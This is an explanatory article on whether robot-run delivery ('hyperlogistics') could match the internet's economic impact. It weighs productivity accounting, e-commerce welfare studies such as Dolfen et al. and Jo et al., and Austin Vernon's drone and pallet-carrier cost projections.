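# Whether robot logistics could match the internet's economic impact

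## What hyperlogistics means and how its effect could be compared with the internet's

Hyperlogistics is the delivery of almost any item within minutes or hours, at very low cost, by machines that do most or all of the work. The machines are warehouse robots, driverless trucks and vans, drones, and humanoids (robots with roughly human shape and reach, designed to work in places built for people). Companies already use some of these separately, but nobody yet runs the whole chain without people. Enthusiasts expect that once somebody does, shops, factories and households will reorganise around cheap delivery much as they reorganised around the internet. Whether the effect would be as large depends partly on how much of the economy is spent on moving goods and partly on how one measures the effect.

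### Where the word comes from

The word "hyperlogistics" is mostly associated with Pipedream Labs, a start-up in Austin, Texas, that builds underground pipes in which small robots carry shopping. Pipedream says its mission is to build an "internet for atoms". Its robots run on rails inside the same kind of pipe that cities lay for other utilities. They carry the plastic totes that supermarkets already use and surface at "portals", where a person, a drone or a self-driving car takes the order. The network served a single location when Deep Tech Week's *Pipedream Labs* profiled the company.

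In *What is hyperlogistics?*, the company Pipedream defines the word as moving items across a city in minutes or even seconds at minimal cost. Shops could then drop their minimum orders, and households could stop storing things they seldom use. Pipedream estimates that two or three million screwdrivers in constant circulation, about one for every three thousand people, could replace the ten billion now lying in drawers. If each loan took an hour from door to door and demand were spread evenly around the clock, the pool could serve some 60 million loans a day, enough for everyone on earth to borrow a screwdriver every four or five months. Demand is uneven, so the pool would have to be much larger, though still far smaller than ten billion.

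In 2024, Pipedream's chief executive, Garrett McCurrach, who also appears as Garrett Scott, gave a more specific test for hyperlogistics in Automated Warehouse's *Pipedream raises $13M to scale underground delivery robots*. People in a city should be able to receive things in under ten minutes for less than a dollar, and send them back just as easily. It is unclear who coined the word. Ben James, co-founder of another tube start-up, Tubular Network, was already using it for a whole industry around the start of 2022, and spoke of an "internet of goods" in Silicon Foundry's *How Hyperlogistics Could Revolutionize the Way We Move Goods*.

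The comparison with the internet was there from the start, and it carries two ideas. The first is about price. McCurrach told the podcaster Eric Jorgenson, in *Robotic Delivery Tunnels with Garrett Scott of Pipedream Labs*, that goods should move as easily and cheaply as data. The second is openness, meaning that any carrier could pass goods to any other, as email providers pass on each other's messages. Logistics people call this the "physical internet". USPS, the US postal service, illustrates it with two friends in one town who order the same socks from different chains; one local depot ought to supply both pairs. Openness may well carry over to goods. The price comparison is more limited, because a computer can copy a file for almost nothing, while every parcel needs its own article and its own trip.

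Pipes are only one way to automate delivery, and the larger economic claims do not depend on them. The blogger Austin Vernon, in *AI's Impact on the Physical World*, makes the case for driverless vehicles, drones and automated handling together, though he does not use the word "hyperlogistics". In its wider sense, hyperlogistics includes these technologies and humanoid robots.

### One parcel from factory to doorstep

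Vernon's example is a firm on the US east coast that makes unusual phone cases. Each case costs less than a dollar to make, but delivering it costs far more and takes one to five days.

A shipment's journey begins when workers label and box the cases and stack the boxes on a pallet, which a forklift driver puts into a trailer. Vernon's rule of thumb is that each such move costs $3 to $5, and a pallet may need five or six of them before it reaches a shop floor. Automated guided vehicles, which follow fixed routes, can take over the forklift's work. The consultancy ChoZan lists them in *Robots in Logistics* as one of the four main types of logistics robot in China. Vernon goes further and proposes a small driverless carrier that would drive into the factory, pick up a single pallet and take it to the customer.

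The next stage is the middle mile, the transport between factories, warehouses and local depots. Trucks do this now, and labour and fuel make up more than 70% of their cost, so the plan is to use driverless electric trucks. Pipedream wants to use its pipes for the same job inside cities.

At the fulfilment centre, a warehouse that stores goods and ships individual customers' orders, workers break down the pallet and put the cases on shelves. When an order arrives, a worker picks one case and packs it. Mobile robots that find their own way across the floor can carry the goods, and robotic arms can pick and pack them. Vernon says that such systems are still expensive and that most operators do these tasks by hand. Humanoids are meant for work that suits neither a conveyor nor a fixed arm, though Deloitte's *The world of humanoids* presents them as adaptable partners for warehouse staff, not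 replacements.

Workers or machines then sort the packed parcel by region, and later by delivery route. Robot arms can do this too. The hard part is gripping objects of every shape, which Vernon suggests avoiding by replacing cardboard boxes with standard reusable containers that simple machines could latch on to. A cardboard box adds about $1 to a delivery that costs $4 to $8.

The last mile runs from the local depot or shop to the customer. Driverless vans and small ground robots could carry heavier goods, and drones could carry light ones. Most drone companies are designing aircraft that carry five to ten pounds over five to ten miles. Handing over the parcel is easy to overlook because a van driver does it in seconds. A drone can set the parcel down, but a ground vehicle has to unload itself or wait for the customer to come out. A humanoid robot is worth considering for this step because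 of stairs, gates and lifts. Pipedream's solution is a drawer inside the home that opens on to the delivery network.

### Why the last mile costs most

A driver costs about the same whatever the vehicle carries. Vernon compares a truck driver hauling 30 tons with a van driver carrying 500 pounds of packages, so the van driver's wage is spread over 1/120 of the weight. The van also weighs more relative to its load, and its driver unloads parcels one by one, while a forklift would lift a whole pallet. Vernon puts the cost to move one ton one mile at $0.10 to $0.30 for a full truck and $15 to $200 for local delivery. Small loads are expensive even over long distances. He paid $376, including handling, to ship one pallet about 450 miles, when a full truck going straight there would have cost about $40 per pallet.

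Delivery firms respond by filling each van and packing its stops close together. This keeps the price down, but a package that misses the morning van waits until the next day. Sorting, distribution and the last mile still account for 70% to 85% of the cost of a delivery. Shoppers who drive to a store bear a similar cost themselves, in time and petrol. Removing the driver therefore saves far more per item on the last mile than on the motorway, if the machine can also manage the handover.

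### How large logistics is now

The US Bureau of Transportation Statistics (BTS) estimates that transport contributed $1.9 trillion to the American economy in 2024, or 6.3% of GDP, in a release reprinted by Air Freight News as *Transportation services contributed 6.3% to U.S. GDP in 2024* (2026). For-hire carriers, which in BTS's count include couriers and warehouses, contributed 3.3% of GDP. Firms' transport for their own purposes added 1.4%, and households driving their own vehicles added 1.7%.

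That total is too broad for a question about goods, because it includes airline passengers and every commute by car. In FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* series, the official value added of transportation and warehousing was $987 billion in 2024, including $84 billion from transit and other ground passenger transport. Without that $84 billion, the sector was about 3.1% of GDP. Adding firms' own transport raises the share to roughly 4.5%, which still includes airline passengers.

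Industry estimates are higher because they count everything businesses spend on logistics, including the cost of the money tied up in stock. The consultancy Kearney produces the best-known estimate each year for a professional body, the Council of Supply Chain Management Professionals. Its latest figure is $2.40 trillion for 2025, or 7.8% of GDP (Gilmore, 2026, *State of the Logistics Union 2026*). Transport makes up 62% of the total and holding stock 30%. Parcels alone cost $241 billion, two and a half times as much as rail freight. The previous edition put logistics at 8.7% of GDP (AASHTO Journal, *State of Logistics*), but Kearney now gives 8.3% for the same year, so nearly half of the apparent fall from 8.7% to 7.8% is due to revision.

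These totals conflict with McCurrach's claim to Jorgenson that the last mile makes up 40% of the cost of goods. That may be right for a single can of pears delivered to the door, but it cannot be right across the economy. Americans spend roughly a fifth of GDP on consumer goods, and 40% of that would take up the entire business logistics bill. Vernon's statement that logistics is about 10% of the economy fits 2022, when Kearney's figure was 10.2%, better than 2025.

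The transportation and warehousing sector employed 6.6 million people in June 2026, including 1.85 million in warehousing and storage, according to BTS figures carried by the trade magazine RT&S. Allard and Keller, of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, put the sector at 5% of private-sector jobs in June 2024. Their count includes school and city bus jobs but omits people who do logistics work for firms in other industries. FHWA's *Freight Facts and Figures 2012* (2012) gives the example of a truck driver on a retailer's payroll.

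### Four yardsticks

Economists often class the internet as a general-purpose technology: one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term in the 1990s, and electricity is the standard example. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The bigger gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and redesigned their factory layouts. Similarly, cheaper delivery by itself would only save money within a sector of modest size. Vernon expects larger gains from what producers would do next, such as sawmills selling small loads directly to builders without a distributor. Without such changes, hyperlogistics would be a useful improvement to one industry but would not match the internet's economic impact.

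Four measures help to tell these outcomes apart. The first is productivity growth, above all growth in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Nobody observes it directly. Economists calculate it as what is left over after they have allowed for added inputs, a method they call growth accounting:

growth in total factor productivity = growth in output − (capital's share of income × growth in capital) − (labour's share of income × growth in hours worked)

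Suppose a depot sorts 10% more parcels than last year with 18% more machinery and 6% fewer hours of work, and a third of income goes to capital and two-thirds to labour. The machinery adds 6 points of growth and the lost hours subtract 4, so the remaining 8 points are growth in total factor productivity. Output per hour rose by about 16%, half of it because each worker had more equipment. The difference between the two measures matters for robots because a driverless truck that costs as much to own as the driver's wages raises output per hour but does not change total factor productivity. For a whole country, productivity growth is measured in percentage points a year, and an extra half a point sustained for ten years makes output about 5% larger.

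Share of GDP is the easiest measure to obtain and to misread, because it reflects how much people spend on something, not how much they benefit from it. Logistics took its largest recent share of the American economy in 2022, a difficult year for shippers because freight was expensive and interest rates were climbing.

Consumer surplus is what buyers would have paid for something minus what they did pay. If someone would pay $9 to have cough medicine delivered within an hour and is charged $4, they gain $5 that GDP mostly leaves out. GDP leaves out a lot of the internet's value to consumers because services such as search and email are free to use. Economists estimate consumer surplus by inferring how demand would respond to other prices, or by asking people how much money they would accept to go without a product, so the results are less certain than sales figures.

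The last measure is the movement of workers between jobs. Employment totals can hide it, since a sector may lose packers and gain technicians while its headcount stays level. Totals also don't show why employment changed. According to BTS, warehousing employment peaked at 1,939,300 in March 2022 and was about 89,000 lower in June 2026, but either robots or slower trade could explain the fall. Layoffs are a poor guide as well. Vernon puts turnover among truck drivers and forklift operators as high as 50%, so an employer can shrink its workforce quickly just by not replacing people who leave.

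One technology can score very differently on the four measures. Suppose a town orders 1,000 deliveries a week from couriers at $4 each. Drones then cut the price to $1, and orders triple. Spending on delivery falls from $4,000 to $3,000 a week, so delivery shrinks as a share of the town's economy. But the buyers of the first 1,000 deliveries save $3,000. The 2,000 new orders come from people who valued a delivery at between $1 and $4. If those values are evenly spread, these buyers gain $1.50 per delivery on average, or another $3,000. Consumer surplus rises by $6,000 a week, twice what the town now spends on delivery. The couriers have to find other work, but measured productivity rises as long as statisticians account for the lower price and record three times as many deliveries instead of a quarter less revenue.

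## How large the internet's economic effect has been

The internet reached American homes and offices in the mid-1990s, and productivity growth sped up at almost the same time. Output per hour in nonfarm business (private firms other than farms) grew by 3.06% a year from 1995 to 2004, about twice as fast as in the two decades before. After 2004, growth fell back to 1.56% a year. Those nine years are the best evidence that digital technology can lift a whole economy, so they are the natural starting point for judging whether hyperlogistics could match the internet. However, it is hard to determine how much of the faster growth the internet caused.

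### What computers and networks added to productivity

Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, used growth accounting to divide these figures among their sources. They credited information technology (IT), meaning computers, software and communication equipment, with two effects. Firms that buy IT give each worker more equipment. Firms that make IT also become more efficient at making it, above all in chips, and this raises total factor productivity for the economy as a whole. In short:

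IT's contribution = (IT capital's share of income × growth in IT capital per hour worked) + (IT industries' weight in output × growth in their total factor productivity)

If IT equipment earns 5% of all income and the amount of it per hour worked grows by 15% a year, it adds 0.75 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour. If the industries that make IT have a weight of 6% and their total factor productivity grows by 12% a year, they add another 0.72 points. The actual contributions from 1995 to 2004 were close to these.

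| Percentage points a year | 1974–1995 | 1995–2004 | 2004–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour | 1.56 | 3.06 | 1.56 |
| From using IT | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| From producing IT | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| IT in total | 0.77 | 1.50 | 0.64 |

IT's contribution rose by 0.73 points in 1995, about half of the acceleration. The rest came from total factor productivity in other industries, whose contribution jumped from 0.13 points to 0.90 and then dropped to 0.06. Growth accounting does not identify the cause of that jump, but it could well have been IT. For example, a supermarket chain that links its tills to its suppliers can hold less stock and employ fewer people in the back room. The linked tills count as IT capital, while the savings in stock and staff count as higher total factor productivity in retailing.

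Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, find it plausible that by the mid-2000s firms all along the supply chain, from factory to shop, had already made most of the savings in stock, waste and staff that IT allowed. Wholesale and retail trade, which had gained a great deal from IT, then began to pull total factor productivity down. With hindsight, they see a one-time rise in the level of productivity rather than the permanently faster growth many people had hoped for at the time. Some of the gains economists credit to the internet era therefore came from better logistics, and hyperlogistics cannot make those savings again.

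Production also moved abroad. The share of American business output that came from making computers, communication equipment and chips fell by more than 70% from its peak in 2000, so later advances in hardware added less to American productivity. American output per hour grew 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 but only 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2015, according to Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago. He calculates that if that gap lasted 25 years, it would compound to a 45% difference in income per person.

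The commentator in Equitable Growth's *Must-read* gives technology less of the credit, pointing out that demand was also unusually strong in that decade, and would attribute 30% to 50% of the burst to demand. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel do correct for how hard firms worked their existing staff and machines, and the correction for 1995 to 2004 is only 0.06 points. But it would miss cases where a firm bought a new stock-control system because its sales were booming, so the objection still has some force.

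Even the half that growth accounting assigns directly to IT is large compared with logistics spending. An extra 0.73 percentage points of growth a year for nine years leaves output per hour nearly 7% higher. Nonfarm business produces roughly three-quarters of GDP, so the gain is worth about 5% of GDP. American firms spend 7.8% of GDP on logistics, and hyperlogistics would have to cut that spending by about two-thirds to match the gain through cost savings alone.

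### Separating the internet from the computer

Growth accounts have no separate category for the internet. A retailer's ordering system needs computers, software and a network, and each would be worth little without the others. The nearest category is communication equipment, which added 0.20 percentage points a year to growth from 1995 to 2004, 0.13 through its use and 0.07 through its production. That figure includes ordinary telephone equipment but excludes servers and web pages, so it probably understates the internet's contribution.

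The full 1.50 points a year that IT contributed is too high an estimate of the internet's effect, because IT already added 0.77 points a year between 1974 and 1995, when hardly any firms were online. The difference of 0.73 points is a more reasonable estimate, but not all of it came from the internet. Chip-making alone accounts for 0.28 points of it, and faster chips would have helped even firms without internet connections.

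The economic gains from a new technology can take years to appear in productivity data. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer revolution was visible everywhere except in the productivity data. Oliner and Sichel later showed that this was because computers were still too small a part of the capital stock to matter much. Factories also took decades to gain from electricity. A few thousand delivery robots would likewise be too few to show up in national statistics, whatever their eventual effect, so weak productivity figures in the early years would be poor evidence against hyperlogistics.

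### Broadband across countries

Places got fast connections at different times, so economists can compare places as well as decades. Czernich, Falck and colleagues (2011), in *Broadband Infrastructure and Economic Growth*, studied rich countries from 1996 to 2007. Richer countries buy more broadband, so a plain comparison would confuse cause and effect. To avoid this, they predicted each country's broadband use from the reach of its older telephone and cable television networks, which carried most early broadband. They found that ten more broadband subscriptions per hundred people raised annual growth in GDP per head by 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points.

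This estimate is hard to believe if taken literally. By 2007 rich countries had around 20 subscriptions per hundred people, which implies that broadband was adding 1.8 to 3 points of growth a year, about as much as those economies were growing in total. The old networks may also have been correlated with other things that helped growth, such as good infrastructure in general. The study is stronger evidence that broadband helped growth than it is for the size of the effect.

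The best-known work on poorer countries is Hjort and Poulsen (2019), *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*. Undersea cables reached the African coast at different dates around 2010, and only places near the main land cables could use the new capacity. Hjort and Poulsen compared employment in those places with employment further away, before and after each cable landed. They found that employment in the connected places rose by 3% to 13%, depending on the survey, with little sign that the jobs had moved from unconnected areas. In a 2024 comment, the economist David Roodman located the survey sites differently and redrew the boundary of the connected zone, and most of the effects did not hold up. The true effect could be anywhere from zero to large, and either result would be weak evidence about a country where nearly everyone already has a fast connection.

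### The dispute over gains that GDP leaves out

If productivity growth had kept its 1995–2004 pace, American business would have produced $3 trillion, or 24%, more in 2015 than it did. Some economists suspected that the missing output existed but went uncounted, because statisticians do not price free search engines, maps and social networks. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf tested the idea, reasoning that bad measurement could explain the slowdown only if it had become worse after 2004. Official figures understated improvements in computers and communication equipment both before and after 2004, but the error had a larger effect in the earlier period, when the United States made more of this hardware. Correcting it makes the slowdown in output per hour slightly larger.

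Free services raise a different problem, about what GDP includes. GDP counts the football a family buys but not the afternoon they spend playing with it. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf put Facebook and YouTube in the same class as the afternoon, because users mainly spend time rather than money on them. Brynjolfsson and Oh, whose estimates they use, valued that time and found that free digital services added an average of $25 billion a year to consumers' gains between 2002 and 2011, about 0.3% of business output each year. Over ten years, that comes to about $250 billion, less than a tenth of the missing $3 trillion.

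Another approach counts free services at what they cost to produce, on the argument that users receive them in exchange for watching advertisements. When traditional print and broadcasting are included, this raises the level of American GDP by about 0.5%. It leaves GDP growth almost unchanged because advertising was already a fairly steady share of the economy before it moved online.

Asking people directly gives much larger numbers. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being*, asked each participant to choose between keeping a service and giving it up for a set period in return for a given sum. The sum varied between participants, and the researchers built a demand curve from the share who refused each sum. In 2017, the median American would have wanted about $17,500 to go a year without search engines, $8,400 for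 email and $3,600 for digital maps. Facebook was worth about $48 a month in 2016, and for that estimate the researchers carried out some of the offers, paying people who stayed off the site.

These figures are the amounts people said they would accept to give up a service for a year, and there are good reasons not to add them together and call the sum the internet's economic effect. No respondent went a year without search, so the answers are guesses about a life that few of them could picture. Income also doesn't limit the amount people can say they would accept. The figures for search, email and maps alone total about $29,600, more than many Americans earned in a year. Adding the figures also counts some losses more than once, because a person without search engines would find online shopping and maps less useful.

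Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf point out that GDP also missed large benefits from older technologies such as television and washing machines. Real GDP was meant to record only changes at the margin, not total value. Comparing the internet's total consumer surplus with hyperlogistics' effect on GDP would therefore unfairly favour the internet. However, the choice experiments valued online shopping at a modest $842 a year, and it is the only service for which researchers can check the answer against what people actually do.

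### What online shopping is worth

Online shopping depends on logistics as well as the internet, since most goods ordered online have to be delivered. In *Assessing the Gains from E-Commerce*, Dolfen, Einav and colleagues (2023) used credit and debit card purchases on the Visa network in the United States between 2007 and 2017, about 36 billion a year. They estimate that online spending grew from about 5% of all consumption to almost 8% over that period. That total includes air tickets, hotel bookings and Uber rides. Online retail alone grew from 3.5% of consumption to 5%.

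The team first valued convenience, defined as buying from a merchant's website instead of going to the same merchant's shop. Customers who lived close to a shop made about 7% of their purchases on its website, while those 40 to 50 miles away made about 30% there. Because driving takes time and petrol, the team could use this pattern to put a dollar value on the website. Dolfen and colleagues estimated that a round trip cost $3.18 for every mile between home and shop, valuing the driver's time at $23 an hour. Having the website as an option was worth an average of $18 per purchase, and the average purchase was $77.

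That figure applies only to merchants with both shops and websites in nine kinds of retailing, which account for about a tenth of Visa transactions. Across all consumption, the gain was at most 0.4%. Only about half of it came from saving shoppers the drive to a store, and the rest came from whatever else made them prefer a particular website.

In 2014, 88% of online spending went to merchants where the same card had bought nothing in person. To value these new merchants, the researchers needed to know how readily shoppers swap one merchant for another, since shoppers gain more from a seller with no local equivalent than from a website nearly identical to a local shop. They again used distance to measure the cost of travel. When the cost of buying from a shop, including travel, rose by 1% relative to a website, trips to the shop fell by about 4.3% relative to online orders. The equivalent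 figure for two physical shops was 6.1%.

They also allowed for the effort of dealing with more merchants, such as longer drives and more accounts to set up. People who spend more do visit more merchants, but they also spend more at each one, and that second part makes up 43% of the difference. The gain then depends on only three numbers:

gain ≈ 0.43 × ln(1 ÷ (1 − online share)) ÷ (4.3 − 1)

With an online share of 8%, this comes to about 1.1% of consumption. Dolfen and colleagues report 1.06% for 2017 using unrounded figures, or about $1,150 per household. Peter Klenow, a member of the team, divides the total into 0.4% of consumption from convenience and 0.6% from variety, on top of what official statistics capture, in *How valuable is e-commerce?* (2019), a brief from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR.

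The estimated gain is sensitive to how easily shoppers substitute one merchant for another. It falls to 0.68% if the elasticity of substitution is 6.1 instead of 4.3. Visa's records contain no prices or items, so the estimate relies heavily on distance as a proxy for price. If people live near a shop because they like it, shops and websites would look more interchangeable than they are, which would lower the estimated gain.

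Households with incomes above $50,000 gained 1.32% of their consumption, and poorer households gained 0.45%. Densely populated counties gained 1.07% and sparse ones 0.67%, even though the dense counties have more shops. Dense places are also the cheapest to deliver to, so cheaper last-mile delivery could easily widen the gap.

Other methods give gains of similar size. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf treat online shopping as a new product and estimate that official figures missed about 0.02 points of productivity growth a year from 1995 to 2004 and 0.04 points a year from 2004 to 2014. The missed growth adds up to about 0.6% of business output. They also show how much the choice of formula matters. One formula values the obscure books that readers could suddenly find online at 3% to 4% of all book sales in 2000, and a more conservative one at about 1%.

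### The Japanese estimate

*The Impact of E-Commerce on Relative Prices and Consumer Welfare* (Jo, Matsumura and Weinstein, 2019) uses price data, which the Visa researchers lacked. Japan's statisticians record the prices of closely matched goods in about 168 cities. Between 1991 and 1996, before online shops mattered, about 35% of a price difference between cities disappeared, both for goods that later sold well online and for goods that did not. Over the next five years, the figure rose to 53% for the goods that sold well online and stayed at about a third for the others. Shops in expensive cities could no longer charge as much once customers could order from elsewhere.

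Online sellers might have chosen goods whose prices were already converging, so Jo and colleagues used catalogue sales from 1999, when online sales were still tiny, to predict which goods would suit online sale. They estimate that the narrower price gaps were worth 0.3% of consumer spending in 2014. This gain is easy to miss because it also reaches people who never shop online, as long as their local shop has to compete with online sellers.

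In an earlier version of their paper, Jo, Matsumura and Weinstein estimate a 0.9% gain from access to new sellers, with a range from 0.5% to 1.4% depending on how substitutable merchants are. *The Impact of Retail E-Commerce on Relative Prices and Consumer Welfare* (2024), the published version, keeps the 0.9% estimate for the period from 1996 to 2014.

The Japanese estimate of 0.9% and the American estimate of 1.06% are not fully independent. Both come from formulas that turn the online share of spending into a gain, and Jo and colleagues chose a substitutability of 4 partly because earlier studies, including the Visa one, had found similar values. Jo and colleagues also assume that physical shops stayed as good as before, and they make no allowance for the effort of using more merchants. Multiplying their result by the American team's factor of 0.43 lowers it from 0.9% to about 0.4%. A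 fair reading of the two studies together is a gain of between 0.4% and 1.1% of consumption.

### Counting the same gain once

A violinist in a small town who orders a shoulder rest from a specialist three states away needs the internet to find the shop and a parcel network to deliver the order. If either were missing, she would go without the shoulder rest, so the whole gain depends on both. Adding it to both the internet's benefits and those of logistics would count it twice. A forecast for hyperlogistics should therefore start from today's online shopping and parcel delivery, and count only what faster or cheaper delivery adds.

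Part of the online gain comes from purchases that involve no parcels, such as hotel bookings. If only the retail share of 5% goes into the American formula, the gain is about 0.7% of consumption instead of 1.1%.

Dolfen and colleagues also assume that sending goods to a customer's door costs the merchant no more than sending them to the shop, which understates the cost of delivering small loads. At Vernon's figure of $4 to $8, a delivery would use up part of the $18 that the website was worth. Robots that made delivery cheaper could return some of that money to shoppers, but the saving should be counted as a gain from hyperlogistics.

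The larger part of the gain came from sellers that customers could not find locally. This part is harder for hyperlogistics to extend, because a drone with a ten-mile range can only deliver goods that are already within ten miles. Quick local delivery mostly competes with trips to the shop, and the estimated gain so far from replacing those trips with online shopping is at most 0.4% of consumption. For a larger gain, hyperlogistics would have to bring distant goods closer, through cheaper middle-mile transport or much larger local stocks. Groceries may be an exception. Only 6% of Visa spending at food shops was online in 2017, so past gains from online shopping include very little of the potential value of fast grocery delivery.

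### The benchmark in numbers

The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles American GDP, put the digital economy at $2.6 trillion in 2022, or 10% of GDP. Its count includes hardware, software, telecoms, cloud services and the margins that sellers earn on online trade, so it covers much that would exist without the internet. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel count only the industries that make IT, and find that these never reached 7% of nonfarm business output between 1974 and 2012. Logistics is already close to the internet's size by this kind of measure, which suggests that a sector's share of output is a poor guide to its economic impact.

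The top of the range for consumer surplus comes from Goolsbee and Klenow (2006), who used the time people spent on the internet at home to value that use at 2% to 3% of the median user's consumption. The choice experiments would give a far higher figure, but their largest estimates are the least reliable, and no comparable experiment exists for hyperlogistics. The figures for workers come only from Africa.

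| Yardstick | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth, 1995–2004 | 0.2 points a year (communication equipment only) | 1.5 points a year (all IT) |
| Share of output | Under 7% of nonfarm business (industries that make IT) | 10% of GDP (digital economy, 2022) |
| Consumer surplus | About 1% of consumption (online shopping only, Dolfen and colleagues) | 3% of consumption (home internet use, Goolsbee and Klenow) |
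| Workers | No reliable change in employment (Roodman) | Employment up 13% in newly connected areas (Hjort and Poulsen) |

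## Cost projections and scenarios behind the case for a large effect

Online shopping has added perhaps 1% to consumption while each delivery costs several dollars. In a July 2025 essay, Vernon asks what would happen if delivery cost less than a dollar and one pallet travelled as cheaply as a full truckload. He concludes that logistics robots would affect a third of American GDP, and gives enough of his inputs for readers to redo the arithmetic.

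### Why a driverless vehicle need not be full

Haulers try to fill each trailer to spread the driver's wage over more goods, and distribution centres exist largely to help them do so. In Vernon's example, a factory sends a full truck of grape jelly to a centre, where workers divide the pallets among trucks that also carry peanut butter, bread and paper plates to the shops. This works very well for a chain the size of Walmart, but it needs enormous volumes, and goods can spend 12 to 48 hours in each centre they pass through.

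Without a driver, there is much less reason to fill the vehicle. Vernon would put each pallet on its own small electric carrier, built on the platform of Tesla's Cybercab, a driverless taxi with a target price of $25,000. Tesla estimates the taxi will cost $0.20 a mile. Vernon expects a pallet carrier to cost $0.10 to $0.15 a mile because it has no seats, airbags or passengers to insure. It could also use a small battery, since frequent charging stops would not inconvenience anyone.

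At $0.10 a mile, shipping the pallet that cost $376 to move 450 miles would have cost $45, excluding handling, the hauler's overheads and the drive back. Doubling that to allow for an empty return still leaves a saving of about three-quarters. However, a full truck costs only $40 per pallet, and a driverless electric truck should be cheaper still. Trucks would probably keep serving busy routes between large sites, and most of the saving would go to people who ship small loads.

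Direct trips also save on handling. A carrier small enough to drive into a warehouse could set a pallet down in the right aisle for about $0.25, while a forklift move costs $3 to $5. Vernon estimates the total handling savings at $20 to $30 per pallet. He expects prices to fall by 80% to 90% for some shipments too small to fill a truck, and thinks parcels might become 70% cheaper.

### The phone case, line by line

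The phone case sells for $9. Amazon charges $2.59 to stock it, and the customer pays a few dollars more for delivery, directly or through a subscription. The maker must also pack the cases, ship them to Amazon's warehouse and keep spare stock there. Vernon roughly estimates the total logistics cost at $6.

In his future system, workers load the cases into reusable containers and stack them on a pallet, 500 cases at a time. Pallet carriers take the containers through four hubs, where drones move each container to the pallet for its next leg. A drone flies the container from the last hub to a house eight miles away. The order takes 12 to 13 hours to arrive.

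| Step | Assumption | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Four transfers at hubs | One minute of drone time each at $2.50 an hour, plus $0.25 per pallet move | $0.17 |
| 500 miles by pallet carrier | $0.10 a mile, shared by 500 cases | $0.10 |
| Drone flight to the house | 16 miles there and back at $0.03 a mile | $0.48 |
| Total | | $0.75 |

The arithmetic is correct given the inputs. The flight accounts for 64% of the total. Its rate of $0.03 a mile is what some analysts expect drones to cost eventually, excluding loading and unloading. The total includes the drone's return to the hub, but it counts the 500 miles on the ground only one way, even though the empty containers have to go back to the factory.

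The next table makes the assumptions less favourable, first one at a time and then together.

| Change | Total per case |
|---|---|
| None | $0.75 |
| Pallet carrier drives back empty | $0.85 |
| Each transfer takes three minutes | $1.08 |
| Drone costs $0.09 a mile | $1.71 |
| All three changes | $2.14 |
| Drone flight costs $4, other steps unchanged | $4.27 |

The cost of the drone matters most. Tripling it adds $0.96, nearly three times as much as tripling the handling time does. The last row uses Vernon's figure of $4 per delivery for Manna, the cheapest drone operator when he wrote, which shrinks the saving from $5.25 to $1.73. Manna considers $1 per delivery a reasonable goal, which would bring the total to $1.27. For the phone, the drone's cost per mile could rise twelvefold before the new system became as expensive as the old one.

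Much of the drone's cost depends on how many drones one person can supervise. A supervisor who earns $30 an hour and watches 20 drones would add $1.50 to each drone's hourly cost. At 50 miles an hour the round trip takes 19 minutes, so supervision would add $0.48 and double the cost of the flight. If the supervisor watched 1,000 drones, supervision would add about a cent. Vernon says that one person will have to supervise thousands.

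The hourly rate for handling is also a projection. RethinkX's *The Disruption of Labour by Humanoid Robots* projects that labour from the first humanoids will cost under $10 an hour, falling below $1 before 2035. RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts technological disruption, gets the $10 figure by dividing a robot's lifetime cost of $200,000 by 20,000 hours of work. At $10 an hour, the phone case would cost $1.25 to deliver if the robot worked as fast as Vernon's drones.

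The phone case is also an unusually good example for his argument because it weighs almost nothing and logistics makes up two-thirds of its price. A 40-pound bag of dog food, by contrast, is too heavy for most delivery drones. Fifty bags fill a 2,000-pound pallet, so 500 miles by pallet carrier costs $1 a bag. A ground vehicle at $0.10 a mile adds $1.60 for the 16-mile round trip. The total is $2.60 a bag, not including handling or getting the bag from the vehicle to the door.

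### From a third of GDP to a gain in GDP

Vernon divides his third of GDP into two parts. Logistics, wholesale and retail make up about 20%, and he expects direct delivery to cut out many of the middlemen there. Manufacturing and construction supply the other 10% to 15%, which he expects firms to reorganise around smaller, quicker orders. But delivery can affect an industry without saving much of its cost. As a first approximation:

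gain as a share of GDP = industry's share of GDP × fraction of its costs saved

Parcels cost American firms $241 billion in 2025, about 0.8% of GDP, so making them 70% cheaper would save 0.55% of GDP. Making the rest of business logistics a quarter cheaper would save another 1.75%, for a total of 2.3%. IT's larger contribution to growth between 1995 and 2004 left output per hour in nonfarm business nearly 7% higher, which was worth about 5% of GDP. The savings within logistics would be less than half of that.

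The rest would have to come from wholesalers and retailers, which make up the other 12 points or so of Vernon's 20%. Cutting their costs by a quarter would save 3% of GDP and bring the total to a little over 5%. The true figure would be lower, because a supermarket's own trucks and stockrooms count in both logistics and retail.

The figure of a quarter has some support. Vernon thinks a building contractor who orders lumber straight from the mill could save 20% to 30% on the distributor's price. But the distributor also gives quotes, advises customers and deals with small accounts, and Vernon expects mills to take over this work with AI that prices orders instantly. That part of the saving comes from office software and doesn't require robots. Shops also spend heavily on things that have little to do with moving goods, such as sales staff and attractive premises, and Vernon expects grocery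 shops to survive with finer displays.

The strongest argument for a larger effect concerns the new things producers would do, which a calculation of savings leaves out. Vernon expects firms to make smaller batches within hours of an order, and some production to move from distant specialised factories to regional ones. He also imagines central kitchens that deliver hot meals by drone at prices close to those of home cooking. Nobody can calculate the value of such changes from today's accounts. The closest measured equivalent is the wider choice of sellers that online shopping brought, which was worth about 0.6% of consumption in the United States.

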